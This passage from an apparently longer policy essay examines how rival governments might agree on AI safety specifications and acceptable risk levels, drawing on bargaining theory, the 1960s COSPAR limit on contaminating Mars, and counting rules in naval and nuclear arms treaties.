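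Critch proves that an efficient policy chooses every action to maximise

$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,E_A[U_A \mid o] + w_B\,P_B(o)\,E_B[U_B \mid o]$$

Here $o$ is everything the system has observed so far, and $P_A(o)$ is the probability A's model gave to those observations, given the system's actions. $E_A[U_A \mid o]$ is the value A expects from the action according to its own model, and $w_A$ is A's starting weight. The terms for B work the same way. The system uses each nation's own beliefs to judge that nation's interests, and over time it gives more weight to the nation whose model predicted better.

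Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and an event occurs to which A gave a probability of 0.8 and B gave 0.2. The weights become 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1 in A's favour. A second event with the same probabilities would make the ratio 16 to 1. Because A forecast better, it gains more influence over what the system tries to achieve.

Both nations accept this because it works like a bet that each expects to win. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27, more than the 20 they would get from sharing. A robot that gives their interests fixed weights can't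 do as well for both.

This is efficient in the same sense as the duel. Whatever colour the robot sees, the winner gets 30 and the loser gets nothing, while sharing would have given them a total of 40. Critch's theorem is correct, but it depends on accepting the kind of agreement that Mongin considers spurious. Governments should be even more wary than Alice and Bob, because the stake would be control of a powerful AI system, and the losing government would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

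Rare events cause another problem. If both governments use their upper values in the invented case, a harmful year would multiply B's weight relative to A's by 6.25. A harmless year would raise A's relative weight by only about 0.04 percent, so A would need more than 4,000 harmless years to offset one harmful year. And after a serious accident, a larger say in the system might not be worth much to B.

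A milder version seems more practical. The governments could forecast frequent events, such as failures of the filter in routine tests, and use each government's accuracy to adjust how much its world model counts in the average. They would leave the specification alone. This would be less efficient than Critch's approach, but a government that forecasts well would gain influence only over the forecasts.

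Critch acknowledges several obstacles. His theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. If B has seen evidence that A hasn't, A may want to trade for it, perhaps by giving up some of its weight. The parties may also have a reason to misreport their beliefs. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, so even a policy that serves only A is efficient.

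### Bargaining over the specification

John Nash proposed a way to fill this gap in 1950. For each agreement, the parties calculate how much each would gain over having no agreement, and they choose the one with the largest product of gains. Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions. It can't be changed to benefit one party without hurting another, treats parties in identical positions alike, doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures value, and stays the same if the parties remove options they wouldn't have chosen. The condition about units is useful between rivals, who have no common scale for comparing, say, American and Chinese lives or profits.

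Suppose A and B are choosing between three specifications, with invented values:

| Specification | Value to A | Value to B | Product if both get 0 without a deal | Product if A gets 5 without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's draft | 9 | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| Compromise | 6 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| B's draft | 2 | 8 | 16 | A refuses |

If neither government gets anything without a deal, the compromise wins with a product of 30. If A can get 5 without a deal, its gain from the compromise falls from 6 to 1, and A's own draft wins with a product of 8, against 5 for the compromise. B's value then drops from 5 to 2, although the three specifications are the same.

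The outcome without a deal is called the disagreement point, and a better one often helps a negotiator more than a good argument does. In this example, A's draft wins if A's disagreement point is above 4. A could raise it that high by developing a strong AI system of its own, which gives A a reason to race before the talks begin. A could also claim to have such a system without building it, and Critch names this incentive to exaggerate as an unsolved problem. If A claims that it would get 7 without a deal and B claims 3, none of the three specifications is acceptable to both, and the talks fail even if neither claim is true.

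Dalrymple once wanted software to do part of the bargaining. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under the name davidad, sketches a "bargaining solver" that calculates the value of each possible policy to each stakeholder and selects an efficient bargain. The solver may use a lottery, with random numbers from a source that everyone can verify. A lottery can improve the bargain. If A's disagreement point is 5, a lottery that picks A's draft two times in three and the compromise otherwise is worth 8 to A and 3 to B on average. The product of their gains is then 9, compared with 8 for A's draft alone.

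In the same design, stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, then decide whether to deploy it, for example by a weighted majority vote. Software tracks which parts of the world model each stakeholder has reviewed and where stakeholders "agree to disagree". In March 2024, Dalrymple noted on the draft that his thesis for ARIA had made it largely outdated.

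The draft does not say which bargaining solution the software would use, and in a weighted majority vote between two governments, the one with more weight wins. The report on what would happen without the policy is more useful because it is in effect an official estimate of the disagreement point. A government that had accepted it would find it harder to exaggerate its alternatives. But the estimate would come from the shared world model, so each government would negotiate the model knowing that the model would later determine its bargaining power.

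### Research on aggregating safety preferences

The ARIA-funded team led by Markus Brill also includes Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg, Wesley Holliday and Jobst Heitzig. Most of the results its members have published so far are about large groups, such as voters or customers, and some change considerably when there are only two parties.

Dong and colleagues propose a rule that lets a group block an option if every member disapproves of it and they all prefer enough of the alternatives to it. The larger the group, the fewer alternatives it needs to prefer. A group with half the votes must prefer more than half of all the options. In the example above, each government prefers two of the three specifications to the other's draft, so it can block that draft if it disapproves of it. Neither can block the compromise, because each prefers only one specification to it.

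This result is attractive, but it depends on who writes the list of options. If A adds two slightly reworded copies of its own draft, A prefers three of the five options to the compromise and can block the compromise by claiming to disapprove of it. B prefers only two of the five to A's draft, so it can no longer block that draft. Governments that adopted this rule would first have to agree on the list.

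Dong and colleagues prefer a refined version, in which a group's power to block an option also depends on how many people approve of that option. They tested several rules on 319 cases in which people had judged AI answers to ethical prompts. The simpler blocking rule accepted an answer without majority approval in 52 cases, while the refined version never did. The refined rule gives small minorities only modest power in a large population, but it gives each of two governments almost a complete veto, because either can block any option it disapproves of as long as it prefers at least one other.

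*Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) considers mixtures of systems, using the example of a developer with two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives harmful replies to 0.1 percent of risky prompts and refuses 15 percent of harmless requests. The permissive version's rates are 0.9 and 3 percent. If the developer sends 55 percent of conversations to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one, the overall rates are 0.46 and 9.6 percent. This satisfies both a safety team that allows up to 0.5 percent harmful replies and a customer who allows up to 10 percent refusals, though neither version alone satisfies both.

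A government could use the same method to reduce its exposure to a system it distrusts. In the invented case, B would accept the system if it did only a fifth of the work and a harmless substitute did the rest, because a fifth of 0.0005 is 0.0001. This assumes that the risk rises in proportion to use, which is reasonable for bad replies but not for a system that could do irreversible damage the first time anyone switched it on.

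*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* shows how to find a mixture that everyone accepts, or prove that none exists, by asking only yes-or-no questions. An algorithm proposes a mixture, each party accepts or rejects it, and the algorithm narrows down where the answer changes. A government would not have to hand over its world model or private tests, but enough answers would reveal exactly which mixtures it accepts. If one party wants at least 60 percent of the work to go to one system and the other wants at least 60 percent to go to the competing system, the algorithm reports that no mixture satisfies both, and the parties know that they need new options.

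Two later papers address cases where no result satisfies everyone. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) minimises the number of parties who reject the result. This makes sense with a thousand customers, but with two governments it treats a result that only A accepts as equal to one that only B accepts. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, a fixed method of choosing whom to ask can guarantee nothing to those it leaves out, which should concern other countries if two powers negotiate alone.

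*Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* minimises the distance between the result and what each party would accept. In the chatbot example, suppose the regulator now allows at most 0.3 percent of replies to be harmful. At least 75 percent of conversations would then have to go to the cautious version, but the customer accepts at most 58 percent. If the developer minimises the average distance, any share between 58 and 75 percent is equally good. If it gives more weight to the largest violation, it settles on about 67 percent, halfway between the two, and violates both limits. The paper measures distance by the shares in the mixture, not by the harm, because yes-or-no answers can't show how serious a violation is. A government that regards its limit as a matter of survival would probably reject such a compromise.

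The governments should at least choose their rule before they see what result it gives for a particular system. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends agreeing on metrics and thresholds at the start of development, while noting that people may still disagree later about whether a system has met them. For an AI safety proof, A and B could also apply the lesson of the two safeguards and exchange their probabilities for each part of the model before they calculate a total. They could not rely on honest answers, because a government that knows how its numbers will affect the result has a reason to misreport them. Dong and colleagues, however, assume that voters are truthful, and the algorithms for mixtures mostly assume that every answer is accurate.

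## Agreeing on an acceptable probability: the 1960s limit on contaminating Mars

In the invented case, Governments A and B had agreed on a limit before they argued over probabilities. American and Soviet scientists did much the same in the 1960s. They agreed that space exploration should have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating Mars with life from Earth, and each superpower received an equal share of that risk. But whether a spacecraft met the limit depended mostly on the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars, which nobody knew.

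Biologists feared that microbes carried by a spacecraft would multiply on Mars, where later missions might mistake them for Martian life or find that they had destroyed it. The International Council of Scientific Unions gave the problem to its Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), founded in 1958. The Soviets complained that Westerners dominated the committee and threatened to leave. *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011) recounts that they stayed after COSPAR opened its membership to more countries and guaranteed each superpower a vice president.

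### How the scientists reached a number

COSPAR's advisers knew that nobody could make a spacecraft sterile at a reasonable price, so they looked for a probability of contamination low enough to protect the science and high enough to let missions fly. In 1962 L. D. Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) estimated that the best available methods could reduce the chance of a microbe surviving aboard to 1 in 10,000. An American conference adopted that figure as its goal.

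In May 1964 a COSPAR study group met in Florence and arrived at the same number. Its report set two limits for roughly the next decade. The chance that a spacecraft meant to land carried even one living microbe had to be below 1 in 10,000, and the chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter accidentally hit Mars had to be below 3 in 100,000.

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague Sidney Coleman had written a formula for the risk. According to *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967), each member present gave a best estimate for every quantity in the formula, and the group discussed the results until it settled on a figure. Meltzer lists the Soviet Union among the countries represented, but *Contamination of Mars*, which Sagan co-wrote after serving as the group's rapporteur, says that the Soviet member, the microbiologist A. A. Imshenetskii, was ill and did not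 attend. The group's report says that a second Soviet member was also absent. Soviet representatives sat on the higher COSPAR bodies that approved the limits, so they accepted a number that Soviet scientists had probably not helped to calculate.

A COSPAR subcommittee recommended a broader limit in May 1966, and COSPAR reaffirmed it in 1969. All missions together were to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a planet during the "period of biological exploration", which COSPAR expected to last about 20 years and include about 100 missions. (Later accounts disagree about the date. One NASA-funded study even places the number in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids harmful contamination but gives no probability.)

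According to Meltzer, this total was divided among the spacefaring nations, with the United States and the Soviet Union each getting 0.44 in 1,000 and all other countries together getting the remaining 0.12. *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (1981), by Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues at JPL and a NASA contractor, also gives 0.44 in 1,000 as the American share and attributes it to a COSPAR resolution. Both accounts are American, and neither describes how the Soviets used their share. NASA's planetary quarantine officer divided the American share among individual missions. Each of the two Viking landers first received 0.072 in 1,000, which was raised to 0.1 after the Mariner missions to Mars had gone well.

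An equal split was sensible for two rivals because it let each design its own spacecraft and methods, and neither had to admit that the other deserved more. But it also meant that a country gained nothing by staying within its share if the other exceeded its own.

### From microbes aboard to a contaminated planet

The model multiplies the number of microbes on the spacecraft by the probability that any one of them gets through each stage of the journey. In the version given by Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*, a chapter by a NASA official, it is

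$$P_c = \sum_i N_i \, P_{st}\, P_{uv}\, P_{sa}\, P_r\, P_g$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of living microbes at launch in one part of the spacecraft, such as the joints or the inside of the electronics. The next three factors are the chances that a microbe survives space travel, ultraviolet light and entry into the atmosphere. $P_r$ is the chance that a microbe gets out of the spacecraft alive, and $P_g$ is the chance that it then grows and spreads.

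We can work an example with figures from the early 1970s. Meltzer reports that a lander like Viking might carry anywhere from 100,000 to 1 billion microbes. Take the higher number, and suppose that all of them are buried in solid material and survive the trip. NASA's specified chance of release for buried microbes was 1 in 10,000. In 1970 the Space Science Board, which advised NASA on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences, also put the chance of growth at 1 in 10,000. The result is

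$$10^9 \times 10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10$$

The result means that about ten microbes would be expected to take hold. It can't be read as a probability, because the formula gives one only when the answer is far below 1. Viking's limit was 1 in 10,000 per launch, so NASA would have to reduce the number of microbes by a factor of 100,000. Hall's specifications allow five hours of dry heat at 125 °C for each tenfold reduction of buried microbes, so this would take 25 hours. With only 100,000 microbes aboard at the start, five hours would be enough. Meltzer likewise says that the uncertainty about the number of microbes made a difference of more than 20 hours of heating.

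The uncertainty about growth was larger still. Jaffe had put the chance at about 1 in the early 1960s, because some microbes did well in simulated Martian conditions. The two Viking landers reached Mars in 1976 and found no organic matter, and their data suggested that the soil contained a strong oxidant. The Space Science Board then lowered its estimates drastically. With everything else in the example unchanged, the required heating falls as follows:

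| Estimate | Chance of growth | Heating at 125 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe, early 1960s | about 1 | 45 hours |
| Space Science Board, 1970 | 1 in 10,000 | 25 hours |
| After Viking, polar ice caps | 1 in 10 million | 10 hours |
| After Viking, deeper soil away from the poles | 1 in 100 million | 5 hours |
| After Viking, top 6 cm of that soil | 1 in 10 billion | none |

Barengoltz and colleagues reached similar conclusions using typical spacecraft. They found that clean assembly would be enough for missions to the surface, but that missions to the ice caps or the deeper soil would still need active sterilisation.

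In this example, making the limit ten times stricter would add five hours of heating, while moving from the first estimate of growth to the last would remove 45 hours. Two governments could spend years negotiating whether to tolerate a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 and leave the growth estimate, which matters much more, to a scientific panel.

### Was it a probability at all?

Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, found a mistake in the formula's structure. Multiplying the chance of growth by the number of microbes treats each microbe's chance as independent of the others', but most of the uncertainty was about conditions on Mars, which all the microbes would share. If 999 out of a thousand microbes die there, the last one probably faces the same hostile conditions.

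In Harrison and North's extreme case, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Mars is so hospitable that any microbe will thrive, and otherwise all of them die. The chance of contamination is then 1 in 10,000 whether the spacecraft releases one microbe or a billion, and the lander in the example would meet its limit without heating. Harrison and North thought the truth lay between this case and full independence. The formula therefore probably overstated the risk from large numbers of microbes, but nobody could tell by how much without a better model of Mars.

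They also doubted that even experts could judge a probability as small as 1 in 10,000 directly. They proposed splitting a rare event into steps, such as a crash landing, a landing near liquid water and survival in that water, each likely enough for someone to judge intuitively. This also lets experts who disagree see which step they disagree about.

Harrison and North conceded that the existing procedure was correct if COSPAR had meant only that the result of the formula must stay below a certain value. But in that case the result was just an index that an international agreement had made official. Rival governments could also agree on a formula, which might be easier than agreeing on a risk, but they would have to remember that a system that satisfies the formula may not be safe.

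### What each side could check

In 1961, according to the National Academies, COSPAR's parent council asked every launching country for the information needed to judge possible contamination. The United States shared details of how it designed and built its spacecraft. The Soviet Union, Meltzer writes, gave few such details and said only that it would decontaminate its craft.

Soviet scientists were more open about methods in general. Hall based his chapter partly on a review by four Soviet authors, who he reports favoured a gas made of 40 percent ethylene oxide and 60 percent methyl bromide. They said it did not damage equipment, which the Americans considered an open question. NASA preferred heat because gas cleans surfaces but does not reliably reach microbes inside solid parts. The Americans also couldn't tell from the gas mixture how well a Soviet crew had applied it to a particular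 spacecraft. The Florence group's parent committee had suggested a "mock capsule", contaminated in a standard way, so that countries could compare their techniques. This would have tested the methods but not the spacecraft themselves. Hall writes that COSPAR urged countries to report on each mission but had not yet achieved complete cooperation.

The secrecy led to a dispute in 1967 over Zond 2, a Soviet probe that may have hit Mars. In *Planetary Contamination II*, Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967) argued that no American effort could reduce the chance of contamination below the level the Soviets had already created. They proposed that the United States find out how many microbes Soviet missions had delivered and would deliver, and limit its own contribution to a fraction of that. They argued that the United States should relax its rules even if the Soviets would not provide the information.

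Sagan and his co-authors replied that someone else throwing a lit match into a dry forest doesn't justify throwing in a handful of your own, because the first match might go out. If there was, say, a 10 percent chance that the Soviets had already contaminated Mars, protecting the planet was worth about 10 percent less, which would justify only a small change in the rules. They recommended spreading American sterilisation technology and giving the Soviets batteries that could withstand the process.

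Their argument is stronger for Mars, because a second contamination adds real risk as long as the first is uncertain. But Murray and colleagues were right that a limit is no longer shared when one side can't see whether the other observes it. Their proposal also shows how a government might respond to a rival's secrecy about AI, by assuming the worst about the rival and using that assumption to loosen its own standard.

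### From probabilities to categories

By 1981 the probability estimates had become embarrassing. The Space Science Board had objected that "the assignment of numerical probabilities to phenomena that are qualitatively unknown is inappropriate", yet it put the chance of microbes growing on the outer planets below 1 in 100 trillion. Barengoltz and colleagues explain that the board proposed this figure only so that NASA could show on paper that its missions complied. The figure was so small that even a spacecraft carrying 100 times the usual load of microbes would comply.

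They listed other problems too. A mission's share of the risk depended on forecasts of how many missions would follow, and projects kept negotiating special values and asking for waivers. They proposed five categories based on the type of mission and the biological interest of its target:

- **Category I:** missions to places of no biological interest, which have no requirements.
- **Category II:** missions to places where contamination could only remotely affect later research, which need brief documents.
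- **Category III:** flybys and orbiters of places such as Mars, which need careful trajectories and clean assembly.
- **Category IV:** landers and probes to such places, which also need microbe counts and some sterilisation.
- **Category V:** missions that return to Earth, which face the strictest rules unless scientists consider the target lifeless.

NASA planned to present the idea to COSPAR in 1982. The probabilistic policy remained in use until 1983, according to the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017), and a 1984 report to COSPAR greatly reduced the role of the calculations, though the proposal kept a probability analysis for Mars landers. The categories were easier to check, because an outsider can tell whether a spacecraft is an orbiter or a lander more easily than whether its risk is 1 in 10,000. They still relied on expert judgement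 about where life could grow, but that judgement was no longer presented as a measurement.

### A number with accidents behind it

Aviation uses a much smaller limit, which works better. European and American regulators ask makers of large airliners to show that any failure that would cause a catastrophe has a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The regulators started from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these were due to failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them. Nobody can test an airliner for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts, which they know from long use. In addition, no single failure may be able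 to cause a catastrophe. COSPAR divided a total risk similarly, but it had no record of contaminated planets from which to derive the total or the shares.

### Limits proposed for AI

In this respect AI is more like the Mars case than like aviation, but researchers have still proposed numbers. Dalrymple's sample specification set its limit at 1 in 10,000. Stuart Russell has suggested that society should accept no more than about a 1 in 100 million chance per year that AI causes human extinction. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), discuss limits on how much a system may increase the likelihood of a specified harm, such as a certain amount of damage from cybercrime. They think regulators, not companies, should ultimately set these limits.

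AI companies mostly define acceptable risk without setting a probability. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had in force in 2025 describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. OpenAI's defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no limit on how likely that harm can be. xAI's August 2025 framework does include numerical targets, such as that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. That target is a failure rate on a test, and converting it into a probability of harm would require a world model of who makes such requests and what they do with the answers.

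The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, explain which are acceptable and leave a safety margin. Developers choose their own tiers, and the code sets no common acceptable probability. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework the same month with "red lines" that a system must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, grades risks by factors such as where and how widely people use a system, but it doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe either.

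No two governments appear to have endorsed the same number for acceptable risk from AI. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on identifying thresholds for severe risks, but China did not sign. Some laws contain numbers for the computing power used in training, but these determine which models the rules cover, not how much risk is acceptable.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

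The argument against numerical limits on AI risk is essentially the one the Space Science Board made about contamination. There is no record of AI catastrophes on which to base an estimate, and the chance of one depends on capabilities, safeguards and human choices that keep changing. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion and prizes for persuasive arguments hardly narrowed the gap. A company under pressure to launch a product could choose a convenient estimate within such a range, much as the board did for the outer planets.

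The case for numerical limits is that anyone who approves a system has already accepted some level of risk, and a number lets others see and dispute it. The estimates don't always have to be precise. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 5,000 times Russell's limit. The experts' figure is about eight times higher still, so AI as a whole fails the test on either group's estimate. Russell would put the burden of proof on the developer, so a company that couldn't estimate the risk would not be allowed to proceed. Sagan and his co-authors similarly put the burden on anyone who wanted to relax the rules for Mars.

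Both sides are partly right, because rough estimates can show that a risk is far too high but are a poor basis for certifying that it is just below a limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then relying mainly on tests for those capabilities. This resembles COSPAR's move to categories and seems the most workable approach for now. But a safety proof would still produce a bound on the risk, and two governments using one would need a limit to compare that bound with.

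Governments should therefore negotiate the least certain input to the calculation together with the limit, including who estimates that input and what evidence can change the estimate. COSPAR's members agreed on a limit of 1 in 1,000 but left advisers to estimate the chance that microbes would grow on Mars, and the advisers' revisions then determined how much sterilisation a mission needed. COSPAR was lucky that this disputed estimate concerned a planet that stayed the same while scientists studied it. Viking could measure the soil for everyone, but governments may learn little about the next AI system from measurements of the current one.

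## Definitions and counting rules that bind one side more

In October 1928 Winston Churchill told a fable in which zoo animals held a disarmament conference. The rhinoceros wanted to ban teeth but called horns defensive, the lion and the tiger defended teeth and claws, and the bear proposed banning everything except hugging.

Governments usually make such demands through technical definitions. A limit means little until the parties agree on what counts towards it, and a definition worded the same for everyone can still burden one side much more than the other. A safety specification for AI consists largely of definitions, so rivals could use it to make the same kind of demand.

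### The weight of a battleship

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each and capped each country's total battleship tonnage. These limits required a common way to weigh ships, because a ship's weight depends on what it has on board.

The treaty's text, which ibiblio reproduces, defines "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition, provisions and drinking water, but "without fuel or reserve feed water" for the boilers, a condition in which no ship could go to sea.

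The treaty left fuel out of a ship's tonnage, so designers could use the full 35,000 tons for everything else. This helped the navies that had to sail far. The British battleship Nelson carried about 3,800 tons of fuel. If the treaty had counted a full load, Nelson's designers would have had 31,200 tons for the rest of the ship. An Italian designer whose ship needed half as much fuel in the Mediterranean would have had 33,100, and could have used the extra 1,900 tons for guns and armour.

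Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) credits this definition to the Americans, who had to cross the Pacific, while other accounts credit the British, who had an empire to protect. Excluding fuel helped both navies and denied Japan, France and Italy the advantage that counting it would have given them. No neutral definition was available, because counting fuel would have penalised navies that needed long range and excluding it penalised those that didn't.

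British figures show how much the definition mattered. *Washington standard tonnage*, in the parliamentary record Hansard, lists Nelson at 33,500 tons by the treaty's measure and 34,600 by the older British one, and the cruiser Suffolk at exactly 10,000 and 11,200. The difference was important for Suffolk because the treaty treated any new warship above 10,000 tons, or with guns above 8 inches, as a battleship. According to Naval Gazing, the negotiators based that boundary on Britain's existing Hawkins class of cruisers. They set it just above ships that one party already had, much as later negotiators set the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests where it would least disturb American weapons development.

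Designers then used the treaty's wording to their advantage. Nelson's hull had compartments filled with water to absorb torpedo explosions, and the water didn't count toward its tonnage. The treaty also let countries add 3,000 tons of protection to existing ships, and the Americans applied this allowance to two aircraft carriers they were converting from unfinished battlecruisers. Each carrier was still listed at 33,000 tons, although it weighed 36,000.

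The definition also let each navy choose some of the numbers. In Hansard (1931), the Admiralty states that it allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings and did not know what other navies allowed. For Nelson's crew of about 1,300, this comes to less than 190 tons, so no navy could gain much by using a different figure. Ammunition was heavier, and the Admiralty did not know how many rounds its rivals counted either.

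A navy could gain more tonnage by cheating than by exploiting the definition. Japan built cruisers well over the treaty limits, and Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent by reporting false draughts (how deep its ships sat in the water). On a 10,000-ton cruiser that is 3,000 tons, compared with the 1,200 tons that Suffolk gained from the definition.

### Counting the bombs on a bomber

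The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear bombers. An observer can count the aircraft but not the weapons each would carry in a war. START I, the arms treaty they signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads and used a counting rule, which assigns a number of warheads to each bomber regardless of how many it actually carries.

Under the START I text published by FAS, each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each Soviet one counted as eight. Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* gives the maximum loads as 20 and 16, so the rule counted half the maximum. This discount applied to the first 150 American bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones. Each additional bomber counted as the number of missiles it was equipped for. A nuclear bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead,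 however many bombs it could hold.

The two allowances were nearly equal, but only the United States had enough bombers to use all of its own. It could carry 3,000 cruise missiles and count 1,500, leaving 1,500 uncounted. With a full allowance of 180 bombers, the Soviets could have carried 2,880 and counted 1,440. But the Arms Control Association lists 792 counted warheads for them, which at eight each means 99 aircraft, so they could leave up to 792 uncounted. The Americans also had far more of the bombers that counted as one warhead.

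New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one. Kristensen (2010), a specialist in nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, uses the examples of an American base with 22 bombers and the Russian base at Engels with 36. If all of them carry cruise missiles, the totals are:

| | 22 American bombers | 36 Russian bombers |
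|---|---|---|
| Counted under START I | 220 | 288 |
| Counted under New START | 22 | 36 |
| Possible at START I's maximum loads | 440 | 576 |

Kristensen called the new rule "fake". He estimated that the United States had 2,100 deployed strategic warheads and that the rule would count about 1,650 of them. For Russia, he estimated 2,600 warheads, of which the rule would count about 1,740. The White House announced that the new limit was 30 percent below the previous one, but Kristensen calculated that both countries could keep deploying about as many warheads as before.

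It is hard to say which side gained. By Kristensen's figures, Russia did, with 860 uncounted warheads against 450 for the United States. *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2010) concludes that any advantage went to the United States, because it had more nuclear-capable bombers. Both can be right, since Kristensen estimated the weapons assigned to bombers and the Center compared the number of aircraft. The Center also points out that neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers in peacetime, so even one warhead per bomber is an overcount if "deployed" means loaded.

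New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from Russian state media.

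Including China would reopen the question of what to count. Western analysts believe that China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so a limit on deployed warheads would hardly affect it.

### Counting soldiers in Central Europe

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over troop cuts in Central Europe without agreeing on a counting rule. NATO called the talks "Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions", but the Pact rejected the word "balanced" because it implied that the side with more soldiers should make larger cuts.

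The first source of inequality was the area the talks covered. It included West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other, but not Hungary, where the Soviets also had troops, or the Soviet Union itself. American soldiers who left the area would go home across an ocean, while Soviet soldiers might move only a few hundred kilometres.

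By 1978 NATO and the Warsaw Pact had accepted a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops each, but they still could not agree on how many the Pact already had. In 1976 the Pact had put its ground forces in the area at 805,000, while NATO had estimated about 960,000.

| | Ground troops | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | about 790,000 | 90,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by its own count | 805,000 | 105,000 |
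| Warsaw Pact, by NATO's count | about 960,000 | 260,000 |

The two alliances were nearly equal by the Pact's figures and would make similar cuts, but by NATO's figures the Pact had to cut almost three times as many soldiers as NATO. If NATO's figures were right but NATO accepted the Pact's, the Pact could remove 105,000 soldiers and still have 855,000.

Part of the gap came from what each side counted. NATO wanted to include everyone on active duty in uniform. The Pact replied that its armies used soldiers for work, such as construction, that Western armies gave to civilians, so a count of uniforms would exaggerate its fighting strength. The alliances also drew the line between ground and air forces differently, which affected how air-defence crews were counted. These objections were reasonable, but the two sides never established how much of the 155,000 gap the objections explained. NATO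 suspected that the Pact had chosen a number that would show equality, but could not prove this without revealing intelligence.

In December 1985 NATO stopped insisting that the two sides agree on troop figures before the first cuts. It proposed small American and Soviet withdrawals, followed by inspections to check how many troops remained. The Warsaw Pact objected to the inspections, and the talks ended in February 1989 without producing any withdrawals.

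The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe succeeded where these talks had failed. It limited heavy weapons such as tanks and artillery instead of soldiers. A tank is easier to define and to find than a soldier. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, and the Warsaw Pact, which had far more, accepted much larger cuts. After signing, however, the Soviet Union transferred three army divisions to its navy and argued that the treaty no longer covered their equipment. The other parties rejected this, and the Soviets conceded the following year.

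### Why governments accept unequal rules

A government may accept a crude rule because it does not want inspectors to check a more accurate one. Kristensen reports that the Americans wanted New START to count the actual weapons for bombers, but Russia refused to allow inspections of the storage bunkers. Satellites can count bombers, so assigning each aircraft a fixed number of weapons avoided those inspections. This does not explain why the number was one, since, as Kristensen points out, ten or twelve would have been just as easy to verify and much closer to the truth. Russia may have preferred a low number because, if bombers had counted in full, the United States would probably have made room under the treaty limit by taking warheads off its submarine missiles, and it could have put them back quickly in a crisis.

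A rule can also steer countries towards weapons that frighten their rivals less. A bomber takes hours to reach its target and can be called back, so it is less useful for a surprise attack than a missile. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes favourable treatment of bombers as a central feature of American policy for some 40 years. The argument is sound, though it also favoured the country with more bombers. New START partly defeated this purpose because it set no separate limit for missiles, so a country could use the room it saved on bombers to put more warheads on missiles.

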